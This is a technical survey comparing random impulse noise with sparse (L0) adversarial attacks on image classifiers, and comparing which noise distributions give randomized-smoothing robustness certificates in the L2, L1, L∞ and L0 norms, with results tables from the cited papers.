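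The new values can also differ, because an L0 attacker may choose any value, whereas impulse noise writes only 0 or 1. If the noise sets all three channels to the same value, each replaced pixel becomes black or white, which are only two of the eight colours with every channel at 0 or 1. Restricting an attacker to those eight colours weakens it only slightly. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that about 90% of the pixels altered by L0 attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images had extreme values. For a linear classifier, the most harmful value for a channel is always 0 or 1.

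### Chosen coordinates against random ones

A linear classifier shows how much an attacker gains by choosing the changes. Suppose each weight is either W or −W, and the image's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both the positive and the negative weights. Suppose also that the classifier errs on 1% of draws when impulse noise replaces m coordinates.

1. Replacing a random coordinate changes it by 0 on average, with a mean squared change of 1/3. The score therefore changes with a standard deviation of W/√3.
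2. The m changes are nearly independent, so together they have a standard deviation of W·√(m/3). For a 1% error rate, the image's score must be 2.33 standard deviations above the boundary, or 2.33·W·√(m/3).
3. An attacker moves each chosen coordinate to the end that lowers the score. If the attacker picks at random among the coordinates for which this is the farther end, the average move is 3/4, and k coordinates lower the score by 0.75·k·W.
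4. Setting the two amounts equal gives m = 3·(0.75k/2.33)², or about 0.31k².

Changing 10 chosen coordinates therefore has about the same effect as changing 31 random ones, and changing 20 has about the same effect as changing 125. The number of random changes needed grows with the square of the number of chosen ones because the effects of chosen changes add up, while those of random changes mostly cancel.

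By this formula, 100 chosen coordinates match about 3,100 random ones, roughly the whole of a CIFAR-10 image. The approximation is rough when the noise replaces this much of the image. If it replaces every coordinate, only the choice between black and white is still random, which lowers the standard deviation by 13%, so the noise matches just 86 chosen coordinates. No more of the image is left to replace, so impulse noise cannot test a linear classifier of this kind against larger budgets at a 1% error rate.

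The figure of 0.31 also assumes an attacker who doesn't choose coordinates by how far they can move. Many coordinates in such an image are already close to the less harmful end of their range, and an attacker who picks those can move each by nearly 1. This raises the factor to 0.55, so 10 chosen coordinates match 55 random ones. Both factors double if the noise replaces values with uniform random draws instead of extremes, because the mean squared change is then half as large.

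The gap is much wider when a few weights dominate. Suppose the label depends on only k coordinates and changes only when all of them are at their harmful end, so an attacker needs k changes. Noise that replaces each coordinate with probability q moves it to the harmful end with probability q/2. It therefore changes the label with probability (q/2)ᵏ, and a 1% error rate requires q = 2·0.01^(1/k).

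| Decisive coordinates (k) | Random replacements needed for a 1% error rate | Share of a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 2% |
| 2 | 614 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,324 | 43% |
| 6 | 2,852 | 93% |
| 7 or more | impossible | – |

A 1% error rate under 2% impulse noise is therefore compatible with very different L0 adversarial distances. The classifier could have one decisive coordinate, or it could have equal weights, in which case an attacker needs to change about 14 coordinates. To tell these cases apart, a tester would have to know how the weights are spread, as with the conversion from Gaussian noise to L∞.

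### How sparse attacks find their pixels

The L0 count changes only when a coordinate starts or stops differing from the original, so the usual gradient methods do not apply directly to it. Early attacks used the classifier's gradient to rank pixels. *PDPGD* (2021) describes one, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly modifies the two most influential pixels until the label changes. The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) starts with every pixel free to change, then repeatedly runs an L2 attack and fixes the pixels that matter least at their original values.

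The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, not gradients, to improve a population of candidates, each of which specifies a pixel's position and colour. It forms a new candidate by adding the difference between two existing ones to a third, and keeps it if it is more effective than the one it would replace. The attack showed that changing a single pixel can be enough to change a network's prediction, so the case of one decisive coordinate does occur in practice. The implementation in Torchattacks, a library of attacks, can also change more than one pixel.

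SparseFool, by Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, approximates the nearby decision boundary by a plane and looks for a sparse change that crosses it. This works well only if the approximation holds for large changes to single coordinates. When Cinà and colleagues ran it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median number of colour values it needed to change was 3,072, which is the entire image, compared with 11 for their own attack.

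That attack, σ-zero, replaces the L0 count with a smooth function:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.1 counts as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the function approximates the number of changed values but has a gradient. At each step, the attack moves down the gradient of the classification loss plus this count divided by d. It then sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero, and raises the threshold if the image still causes an error or lowers it if not. The attack changed a median of 32 colour values for a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, and 5 for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18, whose input has about 150,000 values. Images that the network gets wrong without any change count as zero in these medians.

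Sparse-RS is the attack most similar to impulse noise. It starts by setting each of k random pixels to a random extreme colour. At every step it swaps some of them for other random pixels with random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss improves. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much this rule helps in a simplified model with 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attack can change 20 pixels and succeeds once 10 of them are helpful. Independent random draws succeed at most about once in 70 million tries, whereas a search that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps improvements needs about 300 steps.

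Experiments on real networks also show that keeping only the changes that help the attack matters most. The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to suggest pixels and colours but accepts a change only if the true loss improves. When it accepted every suggestion, 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 images survived. In a close variant of GRS, choosing colours at random raised survival by only 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels at random by only 0.5 to 1.3. Most of the difference between noise and a sparse attack therefore comes from feedback on whether each change helps, which an attacker can get without knowing the model's internals.

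### Salt-and-pepper noise as an attack

Foolbox, a library for testing robustness, includes salt-and-pepper noise among its attacks. The attack raises the amount of noise, in 1,000 steps by default, until the classifier gets the image wrong. By default, it also applies the same noise to all three channels of a colour image. The tester can then count the changed pixels and report the count as an L0 distance.

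Like any weak attack, adding salt-and-pepper noise until the label changes can only overstate the adversarial distance. The result is usually much too high, because many of the changed pixels have no effect on the label or even make the correct label more likely. Undoing those changes is a simple way to show this. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Pointwise attack, which starts from such a noisy image and restores pixels one at a time until it can restore no more without losing the error.

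They compared the two on six MNIST classifiers. One was their own ABS model, which learns a separate model of each digit and picks the digit that best explains the image. Two others, marked "rounded", first convert every pixel to black or white. The table gives the median number of changed pixels out of 784. The last column uses the equal-weights calculation to convert the noise result into an equivalent number of chosen pixels. On nearly black-and-white images, every changed pixel moves by about 1, so n random changes match about 2.33·√n chosen ones at a 1% error rate.

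| Classifier | Salt-and-pepper noise | Pointwise attack | Converted from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44 | 9 | 15 |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 44 | 11 | 15 |
| Nearest neighbour | 161 | 10 | 30 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 13.5 | 4 | 9 |
| ABS | 182.5 | 22 | 31 |
| ABS, rounded | 158.5 | 36.5 | 29 |

Impulse noise overstated the distance by a factor of 3.4 to 16. It was also misleading at a fixed budget of 12 pixels, where the ordinary network kept 91% accuracy under noise but only 19% under the Pointwise attack.

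After the conversion, every noise result is within about a factor of three of the Pointwise result, which gives some support to the view that noise errors and adversarial examples are the same failure. This check is rough because the noise level at which the search stops may not correspond to a 1% error rate. The conversion also cannot correct the rankings, since a larger noise result always gives a larger estimate. For example, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by its closest training image, looked about as robust as the ABS models under noise but was hardly better than the ordinary network under the Pointwise attack.

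Random changes can leave accuracy high even when they affect a large part of the image. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) swapped pixels at random on CIFAR-10, treating the colour channels separately, and described this as a weak L0 attack. With 26% of the pixels swapped, a convolutional network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) kept 63.1% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for an ordinarily trained wide residual network. Such a test can separate models, but accuracy under random swaps at a nominal L0 budget of 26% does not show how well a model withstands an attacker who chooses a few pixels to change.

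### Sparse robustness in 2025 and 2026

The usual evaluation for pixel budgets is now sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with two versions of PGD adapted to L0. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared it with GRS. These are the percentages of test images that the network classified correctly and the attack failed to change:

| Network | Pixels allowed | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
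|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ attacks (Wang) | 20 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks (Rebuffi) | 20 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, trained against L∞ attacks (XCiT) | 50 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

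Changing ten pixels, about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, was enough to defeat the ordinary network almost completely. Fifty pixels are only 0.1% of an ImageNet image. Even these results probably overstate robustness a little. For the sTRADES network, the share of surviving images fell to 56.3% when only images that withstood both methods were counted. Only a certificate can provide a lower limit on robustness.

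The strongest attack also depends on the set-up. Cinà and colleagues used budgets in colour values and about 2,000 passes through the model, and σ-zero beat Sparse-RS on every CIFAR-10 network shown. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* used pixel budgets and 10,000 steps, and Sparse-RS was stronger. It left 6% to 18% of images unbroken on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 19% to 37% for σ-zero. A reported L0 robustness is therefore hard to interpret without the unit, the attack and the length of the search.

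Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models in L0 as well as in L1, L2 and L∞. Two models trained against sparse attacks came first and fourth in L0, but 18th and 19th in the other three norms. A model trained against L1 attacks came third in L0, which is consistent with the fact that worst-case L1 changes tend to be sparse. AutoAttack provides no L0 baseline, so a developer who runs only that standard test would not notice a model's weakness or strength in L0.

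### Does a median filter stop an attacker?

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. Engineers use it against salt-and-pepper noise because an isolated black or white pixel is rarely the median of its neighbourhood. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed the filter as a defence and called it particularly effective against L0 attacks. The follow-up, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), tested a 2 × 2 filter against the L0, L2 and L∞ attacks of Carlini and Wagner. It argues that these attacks are easy to filter out because they change the image as little as possible. That argument applies to attackers who don't know about the filter.

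An attacker who knows about the filter can put the changes next to each other. With a 3 × 3 window, an output pixel is certain to turn black if at least five of the nine pixels in its window are black. Under 3% impulse noise on a mid-grey image, any given window has about a one-in-ten-million chance of containing that many black pixels. An attacker who blackens a 3 × 3 block gets five black output pixels from nine changes, because only the corners of the block revert. Blackening a 5 × 5 block gives 21 from 25 changes. The filter therefore removes almost all the noise but only slightly increases the number of changes needed for a compact attack. It does restrict where the attacker can make changes, because altering decisive pixels that are scattered across the image takes many more of them.

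He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested attacks that included the filter in the model, and these attacks succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of the perturbation was 0.205 with a 2 × 2 filter and 0.214 without one. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 filter reduced the necessary length from 1.38 to 0.61, so the defence made the classifier easier to attack. These results show that the filter gives no general protection. But the attack minimised L2 length, so the results don't show how many pixels an L0 attacker would need to change.

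Median filtering did better in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019), which attacked commercial services that detect prohibited images. The filter stopped most salt-and-pepper noise, most single-pixel attacks and most local-search attacks, even though the local search ran through the filter at every step. A boundary attack, which starts from an image that already causes an error and moves towards the original, lost only about 10% of its success rate when it ran through the filter.

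*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* argues that L0 attacks have a weakness they can hardly avoid. Its detector looks for pixels with extreme values, and the paper reports that an L0 attack adapted to it had difficulty evading detection while changing few pixels. The linear calculation suggests that the difficulty lies in having to change more coordinates. An attacker who limits each change to half the intensity range needs to change about twice as many as one who uses the full range. An attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that changes 5 or 10 pixels would still be very sparse if that number doubled.

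All these tests of filters and detectors predate Sparse-RS and σ-zero. Sparse-RS needs only the model's outputs, so a tester can run it unchanged on a classifier that median-filters its inputs.

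## Which noise gives a guarantee for which norm

A certificate proves that no change within a stated radius alters a classifier's answer, which gives a lower limit on adversarial distance, whereas attacks give only an upper limit. For large networks, the main source of certificates is randomized smoothing, which relies on random noise. One can therefore test the usual pairing of noise with norm strictly, by calculating which noise guarantees the largest radius in each norm.

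### From votes to a radius

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) introduced a guarantee of this kind. It used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a small part of the data can influence a result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then derived the largest radius that Gaussian noise can guarantee. Their procedure works with any trained network, which they call the base classifier:

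1. Make 100 copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Run the base classifier on all of them and note the most common label, A.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many receive label A.
3. Use that count to compute a lower bound p_A on the true share of noisy copies that receive A. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p_A is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise return label A and a radius R.

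The second batch has to be separate from the first, because choosing the winner and measuring its share on the same sample would bias the share upwards. The radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_B is an upper bound on the share of any other label. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) = 1.16. No change with an L2 length below 1.16 can then alter the winner of the vote.

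The derivation of the formula starts with two classes and an attacker who shifts the image by δ, which shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. From the vote count, we know only that the base classifier assigns A to a share p_A of the original cloud. Among all base classifiers with that share, the worst one loses the most votes for A after the shift. It assigns A to the points that are most likely under the original cloud relative to the shifted one, and the other label to the rest.

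For Gaussian noise, how typical a point is of one cloud compared with the other depends only on its position along δ. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so its errors fill a half-space. After the shift, its share of votes for A is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the worst-case base classifier still gives class A more than half the votes after a perturbation δ as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). Here p_A is A's vote share before the perturbation, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal CDF. Any other base classifier with the same initial vote share keeps at least as many votes for A.

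The result is the same expression as the half-space formula, which gives an estimate for ordinary networks when the boundary is nearly flat. Here the expression is a guaranteed minimum for any boundary, but for a different classifier.

### The guarantee covers the vote, not the network

The guarantee covers the classifier that takes the vote, while the base classifier may still have errors very close to the image. The hypothetical classifier described earlier has errors only in a ball of radius 1, whose nearest point is 0.05 from the image. Noise at σ = 0.1 almost never lands in that ball, so a change of 0.05 is enough to make the base classifier wrong but does not change the vote. The vote is right even at the centre of the ball, because the noisy copies of that point also land outside it.

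A good score in a noise test therefore does not certify the tested network. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier papers looked for a link between a network's robustness to noise and its robustness to attacks, whereas randomized smoothing uses a network's robustness to noise to build a new classifier that is robust to attacks. The guarantee covers only this new classifier, which requires extra runs of the network. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card. Predicting from 100 noisy copies, without computing a radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

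The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, p_A is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.2σ. Larger radii therefore usually require larger σ, and the base classifier has to recognise images under noise far longer than any change it will be certified against. At σ = 0.25, the noise on an ImageNet image is typically 97 long, almost 200 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Their best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 used σ = 0.25. It classified 67% of clean images correctly, and 49% of images were both correct and certified at that radius. For a radius of 3, they needed σ = 1, which reduced clean accuracy to 44% and certified accuracy to 12%.

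### L2: Gaussian noise passes

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the changes Gaussian noise can certify from the vote shares are exactly those in the L2 ball of radius R. For any longer change, in any direction, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original input but a different winning class at the changed input.

Gaussian noise is not the only noise that gives an L2 guarantee. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) tried several others whose density depends only on the L2 norm, including uniform draws from an L2 ball. On CIFAR-10 these performed about as well as Gaussian noise, though none did better. All of these noises, including Gaussian, treat all directions alike, and that seems to be the useful property.

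### L1: uniform noise beats Laplace noise

Laplace noise is the usual choice for L1, and early L1 certificates used it. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the certified L1 radius that allows a direct comparison between noise distributions. It applies to noise with independent coordinates and a symmetric density whose logarithm is concave, such as Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. The radius is the value t that a single coordinate of the noise stays below with probability p_A.

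The reason is that an L1 attacker does the most damage by spending the whole budget on one coordinate. The worst base classifier looks only at that coordinate and assigns A whenever the noise there is below t. Shifting the coordinate by t reduces the share of A to one half. For the three noises, the radius is:

- Gaussian: σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)
- Laplace with scale b: −b·ln(2(1 − p_A))
- uniform with half-width a: a·(2p_A − 1)

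The table gives these radii when all three noises have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Vote share p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 1.55 | 2.20 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, and Laplace noise does when it is nearly unanimous. The radius for uniform noise cannot exceed its half-width, here 0.87. The better choice in practice therefore depends on how close the votes are in real networks and which σ the designer picks for each radius.

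Yang and colleagues trained networks with each noise at a range of strengths and kept the best result at each radius. These are the percentages of test images that the voting classifier got right with a certificate of at least the stated L1 radius. The Laplace results use the bound of Teng and colleagues, the previous best.

| Dataset and noise | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Laplace | 48 | 40 | 26 | 19 | 14 |
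| ImageNet, uniform | 55 | 49 | 42 | 33 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace | 61 | 39 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 70 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 18 |

Uniform noise did better at every radius, leading Laplace noise by up to 27 points on CIFAR-10. A radius of 4 requires noise with a half-width of more than 4, on images whose values lie between 0 and 1. A network can still classify some of these images by averaging over many pixels. Another training method, stability training, raised the ImageNet result at radius 4 from 25% to 39%.

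### The shape of the best noise

Yang and colleagues use the Wulff crystal, a shape that physicists have used since 1901 to describe how crystals minimise their surface energy, to explain why uniform noise succeeds. Suppose the noisy copies are spread evenly over a solid shape centred on the image. When an attacker shifts the image, the shape moves with it. Votes from the overlap between the old and new positions stay the same, so only the part of the shape outside its old position can change the result. For a small shift, the volume of that part is the length of the shift times the area of the shape's shadow in that direction.

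The best noise minimises this volume for the worst shift within the attacker's budget. The volume is easy to calculate by hand in two dimensions. For three shapes of area 1, the table gives the largest area that an attacker with a small budget r can move outside the shape's original position, as a multiple of r.

| Shape of the noise | L1 attacker | L2 attacker | L∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
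| Disc | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Diamond | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

An L1 attacker who moves the square sideways by r uncovers a strip of width r and length 1. Splitting the budget between the two directions uncovers two strips of half that width, so it uncovers no more area. An L∞ attacker can move the square by r in both directions at once, which uncovers twice as much.

The best shape for the noise is a square against L1, a disc against L2 and a diamond against L∞. In higher dimensions, the square becomes a cube and the disc a ball. Drawing uniformly from a cube gives ordinary uniform noise, so uniform noise has the best shape against L1, although it is usually paired with L∞.

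The pattern does not extend simply to L∞, where the best shape in three dimensions is a rhombic dodecahedron, with twelve faces, rather than the octahedron that forms the L1 ball. In thousands of dimensions, the best shape is too complex to sample from easily. A round ball approximates it well, unlike a cube or an L1 ball. Accordingly, round noise gave better L∞ certificates than noise of the other two shapes in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

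The theorem compares noises of equal volume on images where the correct label barely wins the vote. It does not prove that uniform noise is best for images with a clear winner, and the table of L1 radii shows that it isn't best for them when the noises have equal standard deviation. The evidence that uniform noise does better across all radii comes from experiments.

### L∞: uniform noise fails

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, calculated the L∞ radius for uniform noise of half-width a:

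R = 2a · (1 − (1.5 − p_A)^(1/d))

An L∞ attacker can shift the cube of noisy copies, which has side 2a, by r along all d axes at once. The old and new cubes overlap in a share (1 − r/(2a))ᵈ of their volume, which falls quickly as r grows when d is large. The guarantee ends once the volume lost from the overlap is large enough to bring the vote share down to one half.

Gaussian noise gives an L∞ guarantee indirectly. A change of r in every coordinate has an L2 length of r√d, so an L2 ball of radius R contains an L∞ ball of radius R/√d. For a standard deviation of 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the L2 radius for Gaussian noise is 1.16. The table compares the two noises at these settings, with its radii in intensity steps of 1/255.

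| Image size | L∞ radius with Gaussian noise | L∞ radius with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 | 5.35 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet, d = 150,528 | 0.76 | 0.002 |

At this vote share, Gaussian noise certifies an L∞ radius 55 times as large as uniform noise does on CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 times as large on ImageNet. Uniform noise gives almost no protection against worst-case L∞ perturbations, even though it is drawn at random from an L∞ ball.

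Even the Gaussian radius is below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 steps, and on ImageNet it is less than one step. Reaching 8 steps at the same vote share would require a σ of 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and 5.2 on ImageNet.

### The dimension barrier

Three papers from 2020 examined whether a better noise could avoid the loss of √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that for p above 2, no noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates gives a radius with essentially better dependence on d than Gaussian noise does.

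Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution at all. They required that it guarantee an Lp radius ε for every base classifier whose top label leads the runner-up by a score gap Δ. For p above 2, the mean squared noise in 99% of the coordinates must then be at least of the order

d^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1 − Δ)/Δ²

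For L∞ the first factor is d, so the standard deviation has to grow like ε√d. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise obscures the image once d is large enough.

Yang and colleagues point out that a lower limit on the noise does not by itself rule out an accurate classifier. Their own theorem directly addresses the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and it holds even if the noise varies from image to image. It assumes that any two images at a distance of at least 1 remain distinguishable after noise is added. For p above 2, such noise can guarantee an Lp radius of at most order d^(1/p − 1/2). For L∞ this limit is 1/√d, which Gaussian noise already achieves up to a constant.

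This accuracy condition is stricter for L∞ than it sounds, because two images that differ by the full intensity range in a single colour value are at an L∞ distance of 1, and a classifier of photographs does not need to tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues observe that sharper images tolerate more noise. Going from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels replaces each pixel with 16, and averaging over those 16 cancels a fourfold increase in σ. The L2 radius and √d then both grow by a factor of four, so the L∞ radius stays the same. A higher resolution therefore need not shrink the L∞ guarantee if σ grows with it.

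In practice, though, σ cannot be made nearly large enough. An L∞ budget of 8 steps on ImageNet would need a σ of about 5, and the networks of Cohen and colleagues already misclassified more than half of the images at σ = 1.

The barrier applies to methods that use only the share of votes. Yang and colleagues note that a method by Dvijotham and others gathers more information about the base classifier and certifies larger radii, but takes about 100 times as long. They also leave open whether methods designed for more than two classes could do better.

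The barrier matters little when the attacker controls few inputs. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) certified language models that classify network traffic as harmless or malicious. Attackers can directly set only 14 to 27 features of a connection, such as packet sizes, so Li added noise only to those. With 25 such features, an L∞ budget of 0.05 requires an L2 radius of only 0.25. On two datasets, between 55% and 100% of samples were correctly classified and certified at this budget. On a third, the share was at most 24% at a small L2 radius with the default training, and adding more noisy examples to the training raised it to about 70%.

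### L0: deleting pixels works better than corrupting them

For L0, the most successful method replaces noise with missing data. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen pixels of an image and mark the rest as blank. The base classifier is trained to label the resulting images, and the final label is the majority vote over many random choices of pixels.

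If an attacker changes ρ pixels, most fragments contain none of them and receive the same label as before. Only the fragments that include a changed pixel can switch their vote. Their share is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where d is here the number of pixels and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The label is safe if p_A − Δ is still above one half. On MNIST, with 784 pixels and k = 45, changing 8 pixels affects 38% of the fragments, so the winning label needs at least 88% of the vote. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 11 pixels at this k. Keeping fewer pixels makes Δ smaller but leaves the base classifier less to work with.

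| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

The Pointwise attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the MNIST classifier on a sample of 275 images, so the classifier's typical L0 adversarial distance is between 8 and 31 pixels. Ablation greatly reduces accuracy on colour photographs. The same network design reached 93.0% on CIFAR-10 without it.

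Lee and colleagues certified L0 robustness with noise. Their method keeps each colour value with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, each equally likely. This resembles impulse noise, but uses the full range of intensities instead of only 0 and 1. The median certified radius was 4 pixels on MNIST and one colour value on ImageNet.

Levine and Feizi attribute the gap to the fact that the base classifier can distinguish a blank pixel from a real one, whereas a random value may be mistaken for a real one. They calculate that, for ImageNet-sized images and a vote share that certifies one changed value, a fragment carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, compared with about 51,000 for a noisy image from the method of Lee and colleagues. The method still works without a special code for blanks. On MNIST, replacing the deleted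 pixels with the dataset's average grey reduced the median certificate only from 8 pixels to 7.

The same argument shows that impulse noise, at the strengths testers normally use, is unsuitable for L0 certificates. Suppose the noise replaces each colour value with probability q and the attacker changes ρ values. The noise overwrites all of the changes, and so cancels the attack, with probability q^ρ. In every other case, the worst base classifier switches its vote, so the vote share can fall by 1 − q^ρ. If a base classifier is right on 99% of draws of 3% impulse noise, changing one value could lower that share by 97 points, so the result guarantees nothing. To certify a single changed value at p_A = 0.99, the noise would have to replace more than 51% of the image, and to certify eight, about 92%.

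Some L0 certificates involve no randomness. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) presents Box-NN, a classifier whose certificates hold with certainty instead of with high confidence. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Box-NN gave better certificates than random ablation at most radii.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Most of the improvement in L2 certificates since 2019 has come from better base classifiers. In denoised smoothing, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans each noisy copy, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) starts from this method.

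Using one noise level σ for all images forces a trade-off. A small σ gives high accuracy but cannot certify large radii, while a large σ lowers accuracy at small radii. Choosing σ separately for each image is risky, because an attacker's change to the image might also change the chosen σ. Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they use a second smoothed classifier that predicts the best σ for an image and certifies a radius within which that prediction stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one the main classifier certifies with the chosen σ.

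The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts σ to the image.

| Method | L2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

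Dual smoothing is better than Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But at every radius in the table, one of the two fixed settings is better than dual smoothing, even though Sun and colleagues retrained the classifier for their method and not for the fixed settings. Dual smoothing is useful when one classifier has to cover the whole range of radii. A designer who knows the attacker's budget can choose the σ that suits it. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing was better than all the fixed settings at radii of 1.75 and above, but certified accuracy there was below 9%.

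At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, the best fixed setting certified 57.0% of images. The 20 models in Bunzel's survey that were adversarially trained for this budget had a mean accuracy of 76.4% under attack. Part of the gap arises because the smoothed classifiers are less accurate. Another part arises because 57.0% is a lower limit, since the certificate assumes the worst possible base classifier, while 76.4% is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might lower it.

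The other main drawback is computation time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card. Several 2026 papers reduce this time, but each gives up part of the original guarantee. *RRISE* trains a network to predict the vote and then calibrates its predictions on held-out images.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a test that needs fewer model runs, and controls how often the test wrongly approves an image. On ImageNet with a radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70.1% of predictions using 2,000 runs per image. The test approved 56.1% using a single run, plus 50 for the label. The guarantee limits wrong approvals to 5% on average over future images, not for any particular image. This is a failure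 rate, as in probabilistic robustness, but for worst-case changes instead of random ones.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network only once. They treat the network as linear around the image, derive an approximate distribution of its scores under noise, and sample from that distribution. On small devices this was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. However, the confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the error from treating the network as linear, which could be large because smoothing noise has a large norm.

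### Do certificates make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest input with a different label, but it does not show that the current label is correct or that nobody has tampered with the input. An attacked image can also have a certificate, and the different label nearby may be the true one. A classifier that gives every input the same label certifies all of them but is useless.

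Researchers usually certify clean test images whose correct labels they know, but a deployed system can't count on clean inputs and doesn't know the correct labels. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to drop other protections. They add that published certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search.

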